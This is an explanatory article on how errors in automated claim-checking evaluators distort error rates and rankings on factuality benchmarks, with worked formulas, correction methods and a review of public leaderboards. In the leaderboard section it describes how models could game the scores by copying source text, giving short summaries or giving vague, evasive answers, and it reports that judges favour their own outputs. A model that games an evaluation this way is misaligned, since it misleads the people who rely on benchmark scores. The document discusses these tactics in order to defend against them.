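On ExpertQA, a set of long answers with cited evidence, Godbole and Jia found that GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68 per cent of the supported claims and rejected 53 per cent of the unsupported ones. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B accepted 53 per cent of the supported claims and rejected 67 per cent of the unsupported ones. Both have a balanced accuracy of about 60 per cent. But for a system with a true error rate of 20 per cent, the formula gives a measured error rate of 36 per cent with GPT-4 Turbo and 51 per cent with Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B.

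The two evaluators also often reject different claims, especially on datasets where unsupported claims are rare. So a developer who reads the rejected claims to learn what a system gets wrong would study different mistakes depending on the evaluator.

The differences are larger when whole responses are judged. In TofuEval-MediaSum, a set of interview summaries, people found unsupported content in 49.0 per cent of one system's summaries. GPT-4 Turbo flagged 19.2 per cent, and the MiniCheck model built on RoBERTa flagged 78.8 per cent. Both were off by 29.8 points, in opposite directions, although each had a balanced accuracy of about 69 per cent on this dataset.

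The gap widens because a single rejected sentence fails the whole summary. If an evaluator rejects each of *n* sentences independently with probability *q*, it fails a fraction 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ of the summaries. For this system, the error rates for single sentences were 6.3 per cent with GPT-4 Turbo, 19.2 per cent with human labels and 31.4 per cent with the MiniCheck model. With four sentences per summary, the formula gives 23, 57 and 78 per cent, which is roughly what Godbole and Jia measured.

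Errors were even larger for some of RAGTruth's business descriptions, which language models wrote from structured data. People found unsupported content in 5.8 per cent of the ones GPT-4 wrote, but the MiniCheck model built on Flan-T5 rejected 72.3 per cent of them.

Benchmark builders also use the best system's error rate to judge how much room for improvement a task has left. On single sentences in TofuEval-MediaSum, the lowest true error rate was 18.6 per cent, but it would appear to be 6.3 per cent with GPT-4 Turbo as the evaluator and 29.7 per cent with the RoBERTa model. The benchmark could therefore look nearly solved or still difficult, depending on the evaluator.

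### A real pair of systems

ExpertQA contains a pair of GPT-4 systems much like the invented pair. Judging by their labels, one retrieves passages before writing its answer, and the other searches for evidence afterward.

| System | Human labels (%) | GPT-4 Turbo (%) | Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieves first | 20.3 | 9.8 | 18.7 |
| Searches afterwards | 22.1 | 52.8 | 74.8 |

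All five of Godbole and Jia's evaluators score the system that searches after writing its answer 37 to 56 points below the other system, although the human labels for the two differ by less than 2 points. A preference for copied wording would produce this pattern, because an answer written before the search probably shares less wording with the evidence.

But the human labels may be partly to blame. Godbole and Jia cite earlier work in which annotators had information that the evaluators did not, and an annotator who knows a claim is true may accept weak evidence for it. Godbole and Jia also do not report how much each system copied. The example still shows why a second evaluator is a poor check on the first, since all five evaluators agree here even though either they or the human labels are badly wrong.

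### How often evaluators misorder systems

Leaderboard users may not care about exact error rates if the systems are ranked correctly. To test the rankings, Godbole and Jia compared pairs of systems on eight datasets. They checked whether the error rates in each pair differed significantly (p < 0.05), first using human labels and then using the evaluator's verdicts. A pair counts as misordered if the difference is significant under only one of the two, or significant under both but in opposite directions.

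By this definition, GPT-4 Turbo misordered 26 per cent of pairs on average. Godbole and Jia give 20 per cent for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, though their results for the eight datasets average closer to 23. Adding up GPT-4 Turbo's results gives a clearer picture of its mistakes:

| According to human labels | Pairs | GPT-4 Turbo finds the same | GPT-4 Turbo disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system is clearly better | 47 | 37 | 10, all scored as no clear difference |
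| No clear difference | 46 | 32 | 14, all scored as a clear difference |

GPT-4 Turbo never reversed the order of two systems when one was clearly better. Godbole and Jia write that none of their evaluators did, but their detailed results show that the RoBERTa model did so once, on answers to web search questions. A large, significant gap on a leaderboard is therefore more trustworthy than one would expect from the evaluators' error rates.

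The 14 invented differences are more worrying when systems have similar error rates. In TofuEval-MediaSum, six systems had true error rates between 18.6 and 20.4 per cent. GPT-4 Turbo scored one of them at 6.3 per cent and the other five at 11.2 to 12.7 per cent, so the first appeared to make about half as many errors. Some of the 14 differences could be real, though, because people may have labelled too few claims to detect them.

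The choice of measure also affects which evaluator looks better. On the six datasets where Godbole and Jia compared complete rankings of six systems, GPT-4 Turbo put about 1.2 of the 15 pairs in the wrong order on average and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B about 2.5. But GPT-4 Turbo made more mistakes about which differences between systems were significant.

### Three ways to correct the score

A benchmark builder who knows an evaluator's error rates can try to correct for them. Godbole and Jia tested three corrections with Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on RAGTruth, which has human labels for six language models on four tasks. They fitted each correction to one model's labelled claims, applied it to the other five models, and repeated this with each model in turn.

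The method called adjusted counts solves the formula for *e*:

e = (q − (1 − TPR)) / (TNR − (1 − TPR)).

Results below 0 become 0, and results above 1 become 1. For the invented paraphrasing system, this gives (0.31 − 0.25) / (0.85 − 0.25) = 0.10, which is correct.

The other two corrections move the evaluator's threshold away from 0.5. Tuning for zero bias chooses the threshold at which the evaluator's error rate for the calibration model equals the rate from human judgments. Tuning for balanced accuracy chooses the threshold that maximizes it. The table gives the average distance from the true error rate, in percentage points.

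| Task | No correction | Adjusted counts | Tuned for zero bias | Tuned for balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Answers to web search questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Business descriptions | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

Tuning for zero bias was the only approach that helped on every task. It finds the threshold at which false alarms and missed errors balance, but doesn't make the evaluator better at judging claims. The balance held fairly well for the other models, though in the worst cases errors on business descriptions still averaged 13.1 points.

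Tuning for balanced accuracy can make the measured error rate less accurate, because it gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight, however rare the unsupported ones are. Suppose 5 per cent of claims are unsupported, and a stricter threshold raises the TNR from 0.60 to 0.85 while lowering the TPR from 0.95 to 0.80. Balanced accuracy improves, but the measured error rate rises from 8 to 23 per cent.

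Adjusted counts fail when the calibration model makes few errors. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the lowest error rate on CNN and Daily Mail summaries, 0.8 per cent, and calibrating on it left an average error of 65.6 points for the other models. At that rate, 500 labelled claims would include four unsupported ones. If the evaluator rejects only one of the four, its estimated TNR is 0.25, even if the true value is 0.63. With a TPR of 0.98, a model with a measured error rate of 16 per cent would then get a corrected rate of 61 per cent instead of 23.

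Godbole and Jia therefore advise against calibrating on the system with the fewest errors. Doing so worked on one task, the web search answers, where calibrating on GPT-4 reduced the average error from 16.5 to 5.6 points, but this was probably luck because GPT-4 made so few unsupported claims. Calibrating on Llama-2-13B-chat, which made more errors, helped on three of the four tasks.

### Corrections and writing style

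A correction fitted to one writing style can fail badly on another. The invented copying and paraphrasing systems both have a true error rate of 10 per cent. If a benchmark builder calibrates adjusted counts on the copying system and applies them to the paraphrasing one, the paraphrasing system's corrected rate is (0.31 − 0.05) / (0.50 − 0.05), or 58 per cent, and the gap between the systems widens from 21.5 points to 48. Calibrating on the paraphrasing system instead gives the copying system a corrected rate of zero, which narrows the gap to 10 points but still leaves the copying system ahead.

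Tuning for zero bias on the copying system would change almost nothing, because its measured rate of 9.5 per cent is already nearly right. The paraphrasing system's measured rate would stay at about 31 per cent.

The RAGTruth experiment doesn't establish how often this happens in practice, because Godbole and Jia did not compare how much the six models copied. A study of scientific citations gives some indirect evidence that an evaluator's error rates do not carry over well from one setting to another.

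### Anchoring scores to human labels

*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) checked citations in answers about the scientific literature. Four open models wrote the answers using the prompts of two literature-review agents, OpenScholar and PaperQA2, or a simpler baseline. Five evaluators scored the same answers, and their figures for the share of unsupported citations ranged from about 3 to about 18 per cent.

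On a sample of 300 cited sentences, three of the evaluators mostly agreed on which citations had support. But when one rejected a citation, another accepted it 60 to 80 per cent of the time. Goo and colleagues argue that a vote among such evaluators would not help, because the majority verdict would be no more connected to the truth than the individual verdicts are.

Their alternative uses human labels at three points. They choose the evaluator by comparing its verdicts with human ones. When the system looks for a better source for a rejected citation, they score that search against passages that people marked as supporting the claim. And they set the rejection threshold with human-labelled unsupported claims, using a method called split conformal prediction:

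1. Score *n* unsupported claims with the evaluator and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
2. Choose the share of unsupported citations to catch, written 1 − α.
3. Compute k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and use the *k*-th lowest score as the threshold.
4. Reject every citation that scores at or below the threshold.

With 99 labelled claims and a target of 90 per cent, *k* is 90. If a new unsupported citation resembles the labelled ones, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so it has at least a 90 per cent chance of falling at or below the threshold. This holds for any evaluator, although a poor one will also reject many supported citations.

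The guarantee depends on the calibration data resembling the target data. Goo and colleagues calibrated on mismatched passages from the same paper, which are easy to reject and scored 0.20 on average. They then tried the threshold on claims from SciFact, a set of scientific claims that people had checked against research abstracts. The unsupported claims there scored 0.50 on average, and the threshold caught only 37 per cent of them instead of the intended 90 per cent. Recalibrating on claims like those in the target data restores the guarantee, but more citations then need human review.

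Their other results show that human labels are a reliable basis for correction only if they come from the kind of text that the benchmark scores. The formula for *q* implies that a measured error rate must lie between 1 − TPR and TNR. On SciFact, the strictest evaluator had a TPR of 0.25 and a TNR of 0.97, so it should reject at least 75 per cent of any system's citations. It rejected 14 to 18 per cent of those in the model-written answers. The measured rates of all five evaluators lie below the range that their SciFact results allow, so adjusted counts would give each a corrected error rate of zero. The evaluators must have accepted supported citations in these answers far more often than on SciFact.

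A guaranteed catch rate also doesn't make a ranking fair. It sets a minimum true negative rate (TNR) but doesn't constrain the true positive rate (TPR), so the evaluator can still reject more supported claims from a system that paraphrases than from one that doesn't.

### Public leaderboards and their safeguards

Three public leaderboards show how operators deal with these problems. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* ranks evaluators by how well they judge whether documents support statements. It does not rank the systems that write the text, so no system can gain rank by giving short or evasive answers. Its weakness is that it orders evaluators by average balanced accuracy, which is a weak indicator of how they would rank systems.

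FACTS Grounding, run by Google and Kaggle, ranks language models on their responses to requests about a supplied document. A response counts as accurate only if the document supports all of its claims. In the version that *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 judge every response separately, and the score is the average of their results.

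Cheng and colleagues tested both judges on 320 responses with human labels. Their published precision and recall imply a TPR of 83 per cent and a TNR of 49 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 73 and 68 per cent for GPT-5. At those rates, a model that never made an unsupported claim would score about 78. Gemini 2.5 Pro led in December 2025 with 74.2, so judge error may account for much of the apparent room for improvement.

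If the judges made errors at the same rates, a model whose every response contained an unsupported claim would score about 42. But o3 and o4-mini scored lower than that, at 36.2 and 29.3. Either the judges are stricter with these models' responses than with the test responses, or many of the models' answers failed the leaderboard's separate check for evasiveness.

A vague answer is easy to support, even if it doesn't address the user's request. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell and learns only that it "faced challenges". In the original version of the leaderboard, three judges therefore also decided whether each response addressed the request. If all three said no, the response counted as inaccurate. This rule lowered scores by 1 to 5 per cent and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to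 second.

The filter probably misses most evasive answers. In a test on 450 labelled responses, the three judges appear to have missed between 63 and 81 per cent of the evasive ones. Jacovi and colleagues do not state which class their error rates refer to, but if it were the good answers, the judges would have rejected most of those. Since all three judges must agree to reject an answer, the combined filter can catch no more evasive answers than the weakest judge does, or about 19 per cent.

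Vectara uses its own commercial evaluator, HHEM, for its hallucination leaderboard. Models summarise more than 7,700 articles, and any summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Refusals do not count against a model, but the leaderboard shows how often each model answered. The launch chart of the 25 best models included only those that answered at least 95 per cent of the time.

The instructions limit summaries to 20 per cent of the article's length, so a model cannot return the whole article, but they set no minimum. Short summaries have an advantage because each extra sentence is another chance to fail. Vectara publishes the average length of each model's summaries but does not adjust the ranking for it.

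| Leaderboard | Evaluator | Guard against evasive or missing answers | Guard against copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding | Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 | Evasive answers count as inaccurate | None described |
| Vectara | HHEM | Answer rate and average length published | Length limit only |

Copying is the form of gaming that both are least protected against. Vectara agreed in the notes to its *Hallucination Leaderboard* (2023) that a summariser that only copied and pasted would get a perfect score. That score is fair if the test measures only whether the source supports the summary, but it means that a low hallucination rate can reflect either good summarising or copying.

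Both operators keep test material private. Google DeepMind (2024) gives contamination and "leaderboard hacking" as reasons for holding back 859 of the 1,719 FACTS Grounding examples, and Kaggle runs the evaluations. This stops developers from training on those examples, but they can still learn what kinds of responses the judges score highly, because the judges are public models and anyone can practise on the 860 public examples. The operators treat gaming as a risk and do not report a case of a developer doing it.

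Judges' bias towards their own outputs is better documented. Jacovi and colleagues found that judges scored these outputs 3.23 per cent higher on average than those of other models. They used judges from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to offset this, but the newer version of the benchmark has none from Anthropic.

### Checks for a benchmark builder

The most useful check is to have people label claims from every system in the ranking, because error rates measured on one system or dataset may not apply to another. A builder can take a random sample of the claims the evaluator rejected and another of those it accepted, then estimate

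e = q × a + (1 − q) × b,

where *a* is the share of the rejected sample that people find unsupported, and *b* is the same share for the accepted sample. This needs no TPR or TNR from elsewhere. For the invented paraphrasing system, *a* is about 27 per cent and *b* about 2 per cent, which gives the correct 10 per cent.

With 100 labels from each group, the margin of error is about 3.4 points. Labelling 200 random claims without an evaluator would give a margin of 4.2 points. Reaching 3.4 points that way would take about 310 labels, so the evaluator saves only about 110.

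Several cheaper checks follow from particular findings:

- **Sample by overlap.** Evaluators err in opposite directions on copied and reworded claims, so Godbole and Jia recommend checking claims from each part of the ROUGE-2 range. If the evaluator reads documents in chunks, they also recommend testing claims whose matching words are spread over several chunks.
- **Enter some deliberately bad systems.** Besides padded summaries, a builder could enter a system that copies the opening sentences of each source and one that gives a single vague sentence. If any of these ranks near the top, the score rewards something other than accuracy.
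- **Publish length, copying and refusals beside the score.** A reader can then see whether a leading system wins by writing less or by copying more.
- **Repeat the ranking with another evaluator and other evidence.** Amatya and colleagues found that switching from web search to Wikipedia changed precision more than any training method did. A lead that disappears after such a switch is too fragile to report as a win, though a lead that survives may still come from a bias that the evaluators share.
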